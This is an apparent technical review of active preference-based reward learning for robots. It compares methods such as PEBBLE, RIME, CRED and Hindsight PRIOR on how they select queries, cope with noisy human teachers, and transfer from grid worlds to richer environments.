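*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu et al., 2026) removed the need for training tasks with known rewards. Its method uses unlabelled recordings to learn which states the robot can reach and how to reach them. One network describes each state by a list of numbers, and b(A) is the average of these lists over segment A. Any reward that is a weighted sum of a state's numbers has its own code, z, and the policy learns to act well for many randomly drawn codes.

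The preference answers then determine z through the Bradley–Terry model, with z · b(A) as the score of segment A. With b fixed, this is the linear reward model again, but with learned features. The loss has no misleading local minima, so finding z is much easier than training a reward network. But z typically has a few hundred numbers instead of ANOLE's five, and the search isn't limited to a small pool. Yang and colleagues normally used 2,000 labelled pairs per task. With 200 pairs, performance on four tasks for a four-legged robot fell by only about 10%. With 2,000 pairs, performance declined gradually as they increased the share of wrong answers to 20%, but the method still outperformed the other preference-based methods.

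Finding the code was often not enough. The table shows the average return over four tasks for each type of robot, with simulated answers.

| Robot | Best earlier preference method | Finding the code only | Also fine-tuning the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point moving to a corner | 338 | 69 | 571 |

(The paper prints an average of 345 for finding the code only on Cheetah, but its four task scores average 424.)

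Fine-tuning adapts the networks to the new task while the search for the code continues, which makes ANOLE's approach less simple. It improved the average for every robot, most of all for the moving point, the simplest of the four. Yang and colleagues attribute the point's remaining failures mainly to the recordings, which cover some parts of the space poorly. For the bottom-right corner, the average return was only 6 even after fine-tuning.

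## Can people answer the queries that algorithms prefer?

A simulated teacher adds up the true reward of each segment, so it can distinguish totals that differ by a thousandth. A person has to see the difference in video clips, and the queries that algorithms prefer are often hard to judge by eye. For example, a robot arm's reward models may all score a closed drawer above an open one but still disagree about details, such as the angle of the wrist on the way to the handle. An algorithm that picks queries by ensemble disagreement then selects two clips that differ only in the wrist angle, and a person might have to guess which is better.

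Choosing queries by information gain avoids pairs that people would answer at random under every candidate reward, but only if the model of how well people judge is accurate.

### Trials with human users

Hejna and Sadigh ran into this problem when they tested their pretrained reward model with people. The pairs selected by disagreement often looked identical, differing only slightly in the positions of the robot's joints. They therefore let users skip queries, although skipped queries still counted towards the budget. They also drew more queries at random, including the first half of the queries in the two robot-arm tasks, and let the robot train for longer between sessions.

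In the main trial, one expert who knew both the method and the benchmarks taught four tasks, two from Meta-World and two based on the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots. For each task, the expert trained two policies with the few-shot method and two with PEBBLE, all at the same time.

| Task | Queries per policy | Time until the last answer |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a point to an unknown goal | 36 | 22 minutes |
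| Reaching an unknown goal with a simple arm | 48 | 28 minutes |
| Closing a window | 64 | 45 minutes |
| Closing a door | 100 | 1 hour |

The times include training between sessions. With the few-shot method, the robot got closer to the goal in the first two tasks. PEBBLE couldn't solve the window task at all, but it made real progress on the door task. This is probably because pushing the door is enough, and PEBBLE had no pretrained reward for grasping the handle first.

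Hejna and Sadigh report that the expert skipped few queries and mostly agreed with the true reward, but they show the shares of correct, wrong and skipped answers only in a bar chart without numbers. In the window and door tasks, the expert skipped fewer queries and made fewer mistakes with the few-shot method than with PEBBLE. Pretraining therefore seems to have improved the queries as well as the reward model, probably because the pretrained reward drew the arm towards objects, which made the clips easier to tell apart. Near the end of the window task, for example, one few-shot query compared a closed window with an open one, while a PEBBLE query compared two similar arm positions.

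Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, repeated the reaching task. The few-shot method did better than PEBBLE for all four users. Its performance dropped only when a user agreed with the true reward on fewer than 75% of answers, though this threshold is rough because each person trained only one policy per method. No trial left out the skip option and the extra random queries, so the results don't show how much these changes helped.

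### Teachers that make mistakes

To test such problems without recruiting people, *B-Pref* defines simulated teachers with different flaws. One gives the wrong answer to 10% of queries, however easy they are. Another follows the Bradley–Terry model and makes mistakes mainly when two clips are almost equally good. A short-sighted teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two-thirds of the weight.

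Two other teachers never choose the worse segment but sometimes decline to choose. One skips a query if neither segment earns enough reward, and the other declares a tie if the totals are close. Both use a threshold of one-tenth of the current policy's average reward over a segment of that length, so the threshold rises as the robot improves.

Wrong answers did the most damage in the benchmark's tests. On the four-legged robot, ties and skips led to better policies than perfect answers did. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of wrong answers on PEBBLE. The table gives the return under the true reward for the walking tasks and the success rate for the arm tasks.

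| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Declares ties | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skips queries | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 100% | 48% |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

The results for hammering varied so much between runs that the differences among its first four rows mean little. The last row understates the harm done by wrong labels, because Cheng and colleagues gave PEBBLE two to four times as many labels at the 30% error rate. At a 10% error rate, PEBBLE scored 749 on Walker and pressed the button 93% of the time.

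Labeling errors did more harm to methods designed to need fewer labels. Averaged over error rates of up to 30%, PEBBLE scored 692 on Walker, compared with 537 for Meta-Reward-Net and 211 for SURF. PEBBLE also did better than both on the other five tasks.

Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, ignores answers that are too unlikely according to its reward model, and reverses those the model gives less than a 1 in 1,000 chance. This removes many errors, but it may also remove correct answers that would have given the model new information. RIME still needed more labels when the teacher was less reliable. With 10,000 labels, its success rate at pressing a button was almost 100% when 10% of answers were wrong and 39% when 30% were wrong. Doubling the labels raised the 39% to 80%.

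Real people can be even less reliable. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their 100 answers contradicted a reward formula written by experts, compared with an error rate of 6.2% in ANOLE's simpler human trial. RIME still learned repeated backflips from the students' answers and did much better than PEBBLE.

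If every answer had an independent 40% chance of being wrong, 100 answers would carry at most 2.9 bits of information. The students' answers probably carried more, because people tend to make fewer errors on clear pairs than on close ones. Some of the "errors" may also have been differences of opinion about what makes a good backflip.

### Choosing whom to ask

When several people are available, an algorithm can choose which of them to ask, as well as what to ask. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives each person, or teacher, a cost and a reliability β, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model. A teacher with β = 0 answers at random, while one with a very high β almost never errs. The method assumes that all teachers have the same true reward. At each step, the algorithm either asks a teacher or acts on what it has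 learned. It plans several steps ahead, so it asks mainly when an answer could change what it does next.

The most reliable teacher isn't always the most informative, because only a teacher who sometimes errs reveals the size of a reward gap. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, a system recommends conferences to a student. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. If application papers were worth only 6, a different conference would be best. A professor who almost never errs (β = 50) would choose application papers over benchmark papers practically every time, whether they were worth 6 or 8. A professor who sometimes errs would choose them more often if they were worth 8 than if they were worth 6.

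The amount of noise matters, though. With β = 1, roughly two dozen answers about this pair would be enough to tell 8 from 6 with 95% confidence. The noisy professor in the example has β = 0.01 and would have to give about 108,000.

In simulations of this task, the algorithm earned much more when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. With random professors, it usually failed to identify the best conference. But one of the three professors always guessed, and the noisy one would be right at most 52% of the time with the values above, so a random choice wasted about two-thirds of the queries. Being able to choose would help less if the teachers were similar in ability.

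Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate the teachers' relative reliability by asking them the same question repeatedly. Their algorithm works with small tables of possible rewards. They suggest that a neural network version could use ensembles or a Laplace approximation, but it would then have the same problems estimating uncertainty as those methods.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

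A person may also judge one pair well and another badly. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, which appeared in July 2026, therefore lets β vary from query to query. In this model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

log [P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A)] = η + βΔ.

Δ is the reward gap that the person would see after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β measures how much of this gap affects the answer. The default η covers influences unrelated to the reward, such as a habit of choosing the clip on the left or the more polished text. When η = 0 and β = 1, the model is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

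A pair can be hard to judge because its two options are close in value (small Δ) or because they differ a lot in a way that is hard to see (large Δ, small β). Suppose two clips show a robot putting down a cup, and in one of them it briefly scratches the table. The owner would care a lot about the scratch (Δ = 2) but hardly notices it (β = 0.1). The owner then chooses the better clip 55% of the time, the same rate as if the gap were 0.2 and completely visible, so an ordinary reward model trained on these choices would give scratches little weight.

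More answers of the same kind can't correct this, because they reveal only the sum η + βΔ. The 55% could also come from an owner who doesn't care about scratches (Δ = 0) but slightly favours the clip on the left (η = 0.2).

Even if the algorithm knows β and there is no default, hidden differences require many answers. To decide whether the gap is +δ or −δ with an error probability of at most α, the number of labels must satisfy

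n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²).

The number of answers needed therefore grows in proportion to 1/(β²δ²), so halving the attention quadruples it. In the scratch example, the bound is 81 answers for a 5% chance of error, and a majority vote would need about 270. If the owner paid full attention to the scratch, three answers would be enough.

This causes problems for active query selection. Suppose the algorithm assigns equal probability to gaps of +2 and −2 and assumes β = 1. It calculates that the owner's answer will provide 0.47 bit of information, but the answer provides only 0.007. The algorithm also becomes overconfident, because one answer raises its probability for one sign from 50% to 88%, when only 55% is justified.

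Giving the algorithm the correct β would fix the overconfidence, but the algorithm might still never learn that the owner dislikes scratches. It would calculate that the scratch query provides almost no information and choose a query about something else. Another query of the same kind wouldn't help, because the owner still wouldn't attend to the scratches.

### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

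Uneven attention can also put the fitted rewards in the wrong order. In Xing's example, three items have true rewards of 2 (A), 1 (B) and 0 (C). People find it easy to compare B with C but hard to compare A with either, perhaps because A was filmed from a different angle. The table uses one of the settings for which Xing confirms the result, with 100 answers per pair.

| Pair | True gap | Attention β | Log-odds for the better item | Votes for the better item |
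|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88 |

The majority is right about every pair, but A gets 60 + 60 = 120 votes, while B gets 40 + 88 = 128. When people compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by their total votes, so it puts B first. The fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

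The model goes wrong because it requires log-odds to add up. If A beats B by 0.4 and B beats C by 2, then A should beat C by 2.4, which corresponds to 92 votes out of 100. A got only 60. No set of rewards can fit all three results, so the fitted rewards are a compromise, and collecting more answers only reduces the model's uncertainty around it. If attention were equally low for all three pairs, the rewards would shrink but their order would be correct.

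The compromise depends on which pairs people compare. If they compared A with B one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, the model would rank A first. A rule for choosing queries can therefore affect which item the model ranks first, even with unlimited answers.

### Evidence from votes and response times

Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. The analysis excluded ties and pairs of models that were rarely compared, leaving 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of their total size, measured by weighted squares. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and would rarely produce a figure as high as 4.2% (p = 0.008).

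The inconsistency is real but small. After a correction for chance, using a single score for each model loses about 0.0013 bit per vote. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the evidence for the inconsistency (p = 0.06).

The inconsistency could also arise because the votes combine many people and many kinds of question. Even if every visitor judged perfectly, the votes could conflict if some visitors cared most about accuracy and others about style, and different groups voted on different pairs. Xing found the largest inconsistency in coding questions, where answers are hard to check, but that result could be due to chance (p = 0.088). Mathematical questions showed no excess inconsistency, although their answers can also be hard to check.

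A second case study used an experiment in which the true gap was known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity to the gap, which corresponds to β, varied by a factor of six. By the 1/β² rule, the least sensitive person would need about 36 times as many answers as the most sensitive to settle a close comparison. This supports choosing teachers carefully, at least for tasks that depend on sharp perception.

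The experiment also recorded response times, which averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Response time carried 0.035 bit of information about the size of the gap, while the choice itself carried almost none (0.0001 bit). Xing therefore recommends recording response times to help tell close pairs from hidden differences. The experiment didn't test this directly, because nothing about the bars was hidden, and someone who misses a scratch may answer just as quickly as someone who sees that there is none.

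### Easier queries and better judgements

Several methods try to avoid pairs that people can't tell apart. *S-EPOA* (2024) first trains the robot in a variety of skills without any rewards, then asks about segments that show clearly different skills. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) arranges recorded segments in a learned space so that segments people can easily distinguish lie far apart. It outperformed earlier methods, both with imperfect simulated teachers and with real people.

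*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) changes the robot's behaviour as well as the choice of pairs. Clips from a single, gradually improving policy tend to look alike, so the method trains a new policy from scratch after every ten queries and compares it with older ones. A separate network learns from the pairs that people marked as indistinguishable and predicts which new pairs they will be able to judge. Each new policy's reward is weighted 60% towards being easy to distinguish from earlier policies and 40% towards the learned preferences. The method needed fewer queries than earlier ones to teach legged robots to walk, but each new policy takes about 4.9 million simulated steps to train.

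Easier queries reduce the number needed because people guess less often. But they favour differences that people already notice, so they don't help when the owner misses the scratch on the table. They may also leave out useful questions. When *B-Pref* used a teacher that declares ties, queries chosen for uncertainty produced more ties than random ones but led to better policies. A tie can be informative because it shows that two rewards are close, but only if the teacher has seen everything that matters. If the owner misses the scratch and declares a tie, the reward model wrongly learns that the two rewards are close.

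Longer clips can also reduce the number of queries needed, because small differences add up. If one robot earns 0.04 more reward per step than another, the gap is 0.2 after five steps and 2 after 50, which raises the information in an answer from 0.007 to 0.47 bit. The gain is much smaller if the teacher is short-sighted and doesn't take the whole clip into account. With the weights in *B-Pref*, doubling a clip from 25 to 50 steps increases such a gap by only 7%.

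A skip option mainly improves the reward model's training data by keeping out guesses. It saves no queries if skipped ones count towards the budget, as they did in Hejna and Sadigh's trials. It works only when people realise that they can't judge a pair, which they may not if they have overlooked a difference. Response times add information to each answer without requiring another query, though they may not reveal differences that people overlook.

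Better evaluation aids address hidden differences most directly. A slow-motion replay or a marker on each point of contact could help the owner notice the scratch, which would raise β. Doubling β would cut the number of answers needed for a hard comparison to about a quarter, so the aid would save time if each answer took less than four times as long. Xing proposes experiments on extra time, better access to information and AI assistance, but has not yet measured how much any of them raises β.

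## Do gains in navigation tasks carry over to richer environments?

Researchers have to test the same idea in both an easy task and a hard one to find out whether a gain carries over, and few do. Hejna and Sadigh tested few-shot preference learning directly on robot arms and a running robot, and Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on simulated walking robots, so neither study shows how the gain changes with complexity. Zhou and Biyik did use one method on mazes, walking robots and camera images, but choosing which queries to ask rarely helped much.

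In four other lines of work, researchers tested a new method first in a small navigation world and then on harder tasks involving houses, cars, robot arms or street maps. In all four, the new method kept an advantage on at least some of the harder tasks. The size of the advantage is harder to compare across tasks, because most of the researchers also changed how they measured success.

### From a small map to whole houses

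Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned rewards from demonstrations instead of preference answers. A demonstration contains many decisions, so the number of demonstrations they used can't be converted into a number of preference queries. But they tested MAML, the method for finding good starting weights that Hejna and Sadigh later used, in two very different environments.

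Each training step of MandRIL compares how often the demonstrator visits a state with how often an agent following the current reward would visit it. If the demonstrator crosses eight dirt tiles and the agent would cross only three, the step raises the reward for dirt.

The simpler world, SpriteWorld, is a grid of 400 cells seen from above, with three figures from the video game StarCraft. One figure marks the goal and the other two are obstacles. The penalty is 8 for entering an obstacle, 2 for grass and 1 for dirt. The reward network receives only a colour image of 80 by 80 pixels. After adapting the network to a new task, Xu and colleagues moved the figures and tested the reward on the new layout, which reveals whether the network has memorised the demonstrated route.

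With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL did much better than every alternative, even with figures that hadn't appeared in the earlier tasks. A network trained from scratch caught up after about 20 demonstrations. Ordinary pretraining, which fits one reward to all the earlier tasks and then fine-tunes it, did worse than training from scratch.

The second world was a set of simulated houses, which the agent saw in first-person panoramic images. The agent had to walk to an object or room, or fetch an object and carry it somewhere. The table shows the success rate (%) after five demonstrations.

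| Method | Fetching, known houses | Walking, known houses | Fetching, new houses | Walking, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| Ordinary pretraining | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| Starting afresh | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

Ordinary pretraining again caused negative transfer, lowering success at fetching in new houses by almost ten percentage points. MandRIL improved on training from scratch by eight to ten points for fetching but only one to three points for walking. However, walking left little room for improvement, and fetching, the harder task, didn't consistently benefit more when measured by the share of failures eliminated. In known houses, MandRIL eliminated 23% of walking failures and 17% of fetching failures. In new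 houses, it eliminated 11% and 16%, respectively.

Learning from scratch was a strong baseline because the network saw every possible view of the house, about 2,258 images on average, and could learn useful visual features from them. It would probably work less well for a robot that had explored only part of a house.

The houses were also simpler than they looked. Each image had 61 channels, one for each class of object, so the network didn't have to learn what a cup looks like. The agent moved on a grid, and the algorithm was given the effect of every action. The results show that the gain carried over from an overhead map to first-person views, but not that it would carry over to a task where movement itself is difficult.

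### Asking questions while driving

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) let a robot ask a question in the middle of a task and use the answer to choose its next move. Each query compares two possible actions, such as slowing down and changing lanes, instead of two segments. The robot has already learned how to act under many possible rewards, so it only needs the answers to identify which reward applies.

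The robot asks only if the answer is likely to improve its next action enough:

value of a query = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now.

(The printed formula chooses the best action separately for each possible reward, as if the robot already knew which one applied. That would make every query worth exactly zero, so the formula above follows the paper's description in words.)

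Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, and each step of delay reduces this by 1%. At a junction, the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The robot reaches it in 5 steps if it turns the correct way and 9 if it turns the wrong way. A guess is worth 0.93 on average and a correct turn 0.95, so a reliable answer is worth about 0.02. If the goal is instead either 5 or 25 steps ahead in a long corridor, an answer is worth nothing yet, because the robot should go forwards in either case.

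Myers and colleagues compared this rule with asking at random times and with asking whenever the value of the best action was uncertain. They first tested the rules on grids of up to 15 by 15 cells that contained walls and lava. Their rule generally scored highest for a given number of questions, while the uncertainty rule did much worse than asking at random.

In the example, the uncertainty rule would have the robot ask in the corridor, where the answer is useless, and not at the junction. Moving forwards in the corridor is worth either 0.95 or 0.78, while turning left at the junction is worth either 0.95 or 0.91, so the value of moving forwards is much more uncertain. In the grids, the robot could reach almost any goal eventually, so uncertainty about an action's value had little to do with whether the choice was important. The uncertainty rule also made the same decision every time in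 the same situation, so the robot could get stuck in a place where it needed to ask but never did, whereas asking at random eventually got it out.

The next test was a simulated highway, where 22 people taught a car their preferred speed and lane.

| When the car asks | Questions | Repeated questions | Difference from preferred speed | "Drove in the way I wanted" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the answer is valuable | 8.2 | 0 | 7.9% | 5.4 |
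| At random | 8.8 | 1.0 | 11.3% | 4.3 |
| When the value is uncertain | 10.3 | 8.5 | 14.7% | 4.7 |

The uncertainty rule wasted queries here too, mostly by repeating the same one several times in a row. Yet people rated its driving slightly higher than the random rule's, so the ranking of these two rules in grids didn't fully carry over. The value rule clearly beat the random rule on all five questions that participants answered. Its advantage over the uncertainty rule was statistically significant only on whether queries came at important moments.

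In simulated block pushing, the value rule also scored higher than both alternatives while using fewer questions. A real Fetch robot arm then pushed a cup to a goal known only to a simulated expert. The policy worked on the real robot, but the trial used starting positions from which the policy had succeeded in simulation. The trial also had no comparison method, so it doesn't show how many questions the rule saved.

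The robot asks a question only if the question's value reaches a set minimum, and this setting didn't carry over from the grids to driving and pushing. In all three grids, a minimum of about 0.0012 led to 5 to 10 questions. Myers and colleagues used a minimum about 42 times as high for driving and 25 times as high for pushing, partly because the right minimum depends on the scale of the rewards.

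### Finding the decisive moment in a clip

A preference answer doesn't show which part of a clip decided it. If a robot arm wanders, grasps a handle and wanders again, the reward model may credit the wandering. Verma and Metcalf (2022) tried to identify the important states without more preference queries in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*.

They trained one network to predict the last state of a clip from the earlier ones, and another to predict which of two clips the teacher would prefer. They then estimated how much each state contributed to these predictions and trained the reward model to distribute rewards across the states in a similar way. For this step, they described each state by eight yes-or-no symbols, such as whether the robot was on the left edge or in the bottom right corner.

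The robot had to cross an 8×8 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. With a simulated teacher that made no mistakes, the method learned a suitable reward and reached the goal after 40 queries, while PEBBLE needed 96. But one of the symbols identified the goal corner exactly.

Much of the reduction in queries also came from avoiding a simpler problem with PEBBLE's reward. After 40 queries, that reward correctly decreased with distance from the goal, but it was positive everywhere, which encouraged the robot to keep moving instead of finishing. When Verma and Metcalf forced all rewards to be negative, both methods found the best policy. The new method's reward was still closer to the true one, but a designer could have got the right behaviour from PEBBLE by adding this constraint, without collecting more preferences.

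*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024), a sequel on robot control, does not use the earlier work's symbols. It trains a transformer to predict the robot's next state, then uses the attention weights, which show how much each earlier moment contributes to the prediction, to divide a clip's total reward among its steps. For example, if the reward model gives a four-step clip a total of 8 and the attention weights are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the target rewards are 0.8, 4.8, 1.6 and 0.8. The training loss is the usual loss for mispredicting answers plus a penalty for departing from these targets.

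The table shows performance as a share of what an agent trained on the true reward achieved, averaged over training. The other methods are SURF, Meta-Reward-Net and RUNE.

| Task | PEBBLE | Best of the other three | Hindsight PRIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, opening a window | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Arm, opening a door | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Arm, opening a drawer | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Arm, sweeping into a hole | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
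| Arm, pressing a button | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Arm, unlocking a door | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Walker, walking | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Quadruped, walking | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Verma and Metcalf report that the method reached an 80% success rate on arm tasks with as little as half the labels. This best-case saving was only slightly smaller than in the grid, where it needed 40 queries instead of 96. But the saving varied widely between tasks, with a clear advantage in opening a window and none on the quadruped.

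At least part of the gain came from the attention weights. When Verma and Metcalf spread the total evenly over the clip instead, performance was usually close to PEBBLE's. When they gave the attention targets so much weight that the answers hardly counted, the robot learned nothing, because the targets indicate which moments matter but not whether they are good or bad.

These experiments again used simulated teachers, and the networks received measured positions instead of images. The method also assumes that people care about the moments that help predict a robot's movement. But a scratch on a table may matter a great deal to its owner without affecting where the arm goes next.

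### Designing an environment for each question

The methods above take the environment as given. If a map contains no gravel, however, no choice of routes can reveal how much the owner dislikes it. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, introduced CRED, which invents a new map for each query. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and chooses a query in four steps:

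1. The algorithm draws possible rewards from its posterior and keeps a few that differ widely.
2. It finds the best route under each of these rewards.
3. It calculates the information gain from comparing each pair of routes.
4. It repeats this on other imagined maps and asks about the best pair it has found.

If one possible reward penalises gravel and another penalises distance, their best routes will differ on a map with a gravel shortcut. Bayesian optimisation, a search method, uses the results from earlier maps to choose which map to try next.

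Tung and colleagues learned rewards in one 15×15 grid and tested them in three others. They also learned rewards on an invented street network with nine junctions and tested them on real street maps. The ten simulated users each had different preferences. The table shows how much less reward the resulting policies obtained than the best possible policy.

| Queries | Unseen grids | Real street maps |
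|---|---|---|
| Random routes | 4.4% | 0.33% |
| Routes based on the average learned reward | 6.3% | 0.62% |
| The same, on designed maps | 4.8% | 3.49% |
| Best routes under different rewards, without designed maps | 4.5% | 1.72% |
| CRED | 0.7% | 0.01% |

Compared with random routes, CRED reduced the loss by 84% in the grids and 97% on the street maps. But the gain was 3.7 percentage points in the grids and only 0.3 on the street maps, where it wasn't statistically significant. Random routes already came close to the best possible result on the street maps, because the need to reach the destination determined most of the right decisions. CRED also learned in about 15 queries, compared with 25 for random routes.

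Each part of CRED was less reliable without the other. On the street maps, either part alone did worse than random routes. The random routes didn't have to reach the destination, so they could show more varied combinations of distance, time and slope.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to a lunar lander and a robot arm that carries coffee across a cluttered table. The correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the arm and 0.906 for street navigation. It passed 0.95 within 4 queries for the lander and within 10 for the arm, but never for navigation. A reward isn't necessarily hard to learn just because the machine is hard to control. The lander's reward had only two features, while the navigation reward needed separate weights for route length and several road surfaces.

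Twenty-five people also taught the arm and the delivery robot by answering six queries per task. Tung and colleagues told them which preferences to express so that there was a true reward for comparison.

| Queries | Arm, median correlation | Navigation, median correlation | "Easy to choose" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random routes on random maps | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
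| Routes based on the average learned reward | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

In simulated navigation, random routes on random maps were competitive with CRED, but with people CRED did clearly better, probably because people found the random routes harder to compare. Tests with the simulated teacher had therefore understated CRED's advantage. For the arm, the difference between the two methods' correlations wasn't statistically significant.

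This advantage requires more computing time, because the algorithm has to find a good policy for every possible reward on every imagined map. With 20 maps and 10 rewards per map, it would need 200 policies for a single question. Each policy takes very little time to compute in a small grid, but if a robot needed one minute of training per policy, the person would wait more than three hours for the next question. Tung and colleagues suggest running the policy searches in parallel, or meta-learning one policy that adapts quickly to each reward.

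### Why an advantage can shrink

In a grid with a mud feature, one answer about mud applies to every muddy cell. A network that sees only images first has to discover what the disliked clips have in common, and it may infer the wrong feature from a few examples. In SpriteWorld, the other methods did well on the demonstrated layout but failed when the figures moved, unless they had at least ten demonstrations. They had fitted the demonstrations without learning which figure was the goal. When a network has to learn features as well as preferences, choosing queries well may save few answers compared with the number needed to learn the features.

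A poor posterior can also make the algorithm miss the best questions. Suppose a cleaning robot has learned about wooden floors and carpets, and all five networks in its ensemble treat glass like wood. Because they predict the same answer to any question about glass, the estimated information gain is almost zero and the robot never asks one. If glass had a separate weight, an accurate posterior would show that this weight was still uncertain. Even random selection would occasionally include a question about glass.

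Sometimes the agent can't yet produce the behaviour that a useful question would have to show. Until a robot arm touches a drawer handle, all its clips show a closed drawer, so no selection rule can find a clip of an open one. Tung and colleagues observed a similar limit in agents that mostly followed the average learned reward. These agents stopped producing informative queries after about eight queries, and their accuracy levelled off at around 60%, because they could only show features of their current environment. Clips can also be too short. In the 8×8 grid, neither PEBBLE nor the symbol-guided method learned to reach the goal from clips of three or five steps.

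Another problem is that the policy changes while the algorithm collects answers. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a flat square to a goal. Most queries showed places that the current policy no longer visited, whether they picked them at random or by ensemble disagreement. The answers may have improved the reward model overall, but they didn't help the agent improve on its current policy. The agent learned faster when they picked queries only from its most recent behaviour.

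This remedy also worked on walking robots and Meta-World arm tasks, where it was combined with more frequent training on recent experience. On the walking robots, drawing even 20% of the queries from the agent's whole history reduced performance. The best queries for improving a particular policy can therefore differ from the best queries for learning the reward in general.

Finally, a new task may lie outside the task distribution, although Dong and colleagues and other users of meta-learning assume it won't. The car in the highway study could choose among 100 sets of preferences about speed, lanes, acceleration and following distance. If a passenger cared most about keeping the low sun out of their eyes, none of the 100 would fit, however many questions the car asked.

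Some unfamiliar settings don't cause this failure. MandRIL's gain for fetching fell only slightly in new houses, from about ten percentage points to eight, but those houses contained familiar types of objects and the tasks were of the same kind.

### Why an advantage can grow

Random queries waste more answers when important events are rare. Suppose the owner cares only about whether a clip shows one event, so a comparison is informative only when exactly one of the two clips shows it. On a small grid, the event might be stepping in mud, which happens in half of all clips. Half of all random pairs are then informative, so perfect selection can at most halve the number of queries.

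For a robot arm, the event might be grasping a handle, which happens in one random clip out of 1,000. Only one random pair in 500 then contains exactly one grasp. A rule that could find those pairs would get the same number of informative answers with 1/500 as many queries.

Query selection can only help if the recordings contain a grasp. With 100 clips, there is a 90% chance that none of them contains one. With 10,000 clips, there would be about ten grasps to choose from. Exploration and query selection therefore depend on each other more in rich environments than in small ones.

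OPRIDE's results in the sweeping task fit this pattern. Few of the recordings showed useful behaviour, and choosing the queries helped much more than it did in the reaching task, where random queries already worked well.

### Methods that scale and rewards that transfer

A method scales if it still works when researchers apply it to a more complex environment and collect new answers there. A learned reward transfers if it leads to good behaviour in an environment where nobody has answered any questions. One can happen without the other. Hindsight PRIOR scaled from a grid to robot arms, but it learned a separate reward for each task, so the experiments didn't test transfer. CRED's rewards transferred from nine junctions to real streets, but the method may need too much computation to scale to robots that take a long time to train.

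A learned reward can also work in one environment and fail in another. If the goal is always in the bottom right corner, a network may learn to reward that corner instead of the goal. The robot will then succeed on that map but fail if the goal moves. CRED avoided this problem partly by assumption. Its features, such as distance and travel time, mean the same thing on every map, and Tung and colleagues assumed that the user's true weights also stay the same.

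*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) tested ReQueST, a method in which people answer questions about imagined behaviour. In simulated experiments on two-dimensional navigation and a car-racing game with image input, ReQueST needed fewer queries than earlier methods, and its rewards transferred well to new environments. The best balance between realistic and informative queries varied by task, so a setting tuned for navigation might not suit the racing game. ReQueST also needs a learned model of the environment, which is hard to obtain for complex visual scenes.

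Reusing a learned reward on new maps can save far more queries than choosing each query better. If 15 answers produce a reward that works on 100 maps, a method that starts again on every map would need 1,500 answers in total, even if it chose each query equally well.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the limits of such transfer for small environments with linear rewards and expert demonstrations. Its algorithm chooses the conditions under which the expert demonstrates the task, such as how the robot's actions affect its movement. The amount of data needed depends mainly on how many independent aspects of the reward the demonstrations can reveal, not on how many sets of conditions are available. If the demonstrations don't reveal some aspect of the reward, an error remains under new conditions. For example, if the expert never has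 to choose between ice and a detour, the demonstrations may not reveal how bad ice is. More demonstrations under the same conditions won't remove the error.

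## Do the gains hold for language models?

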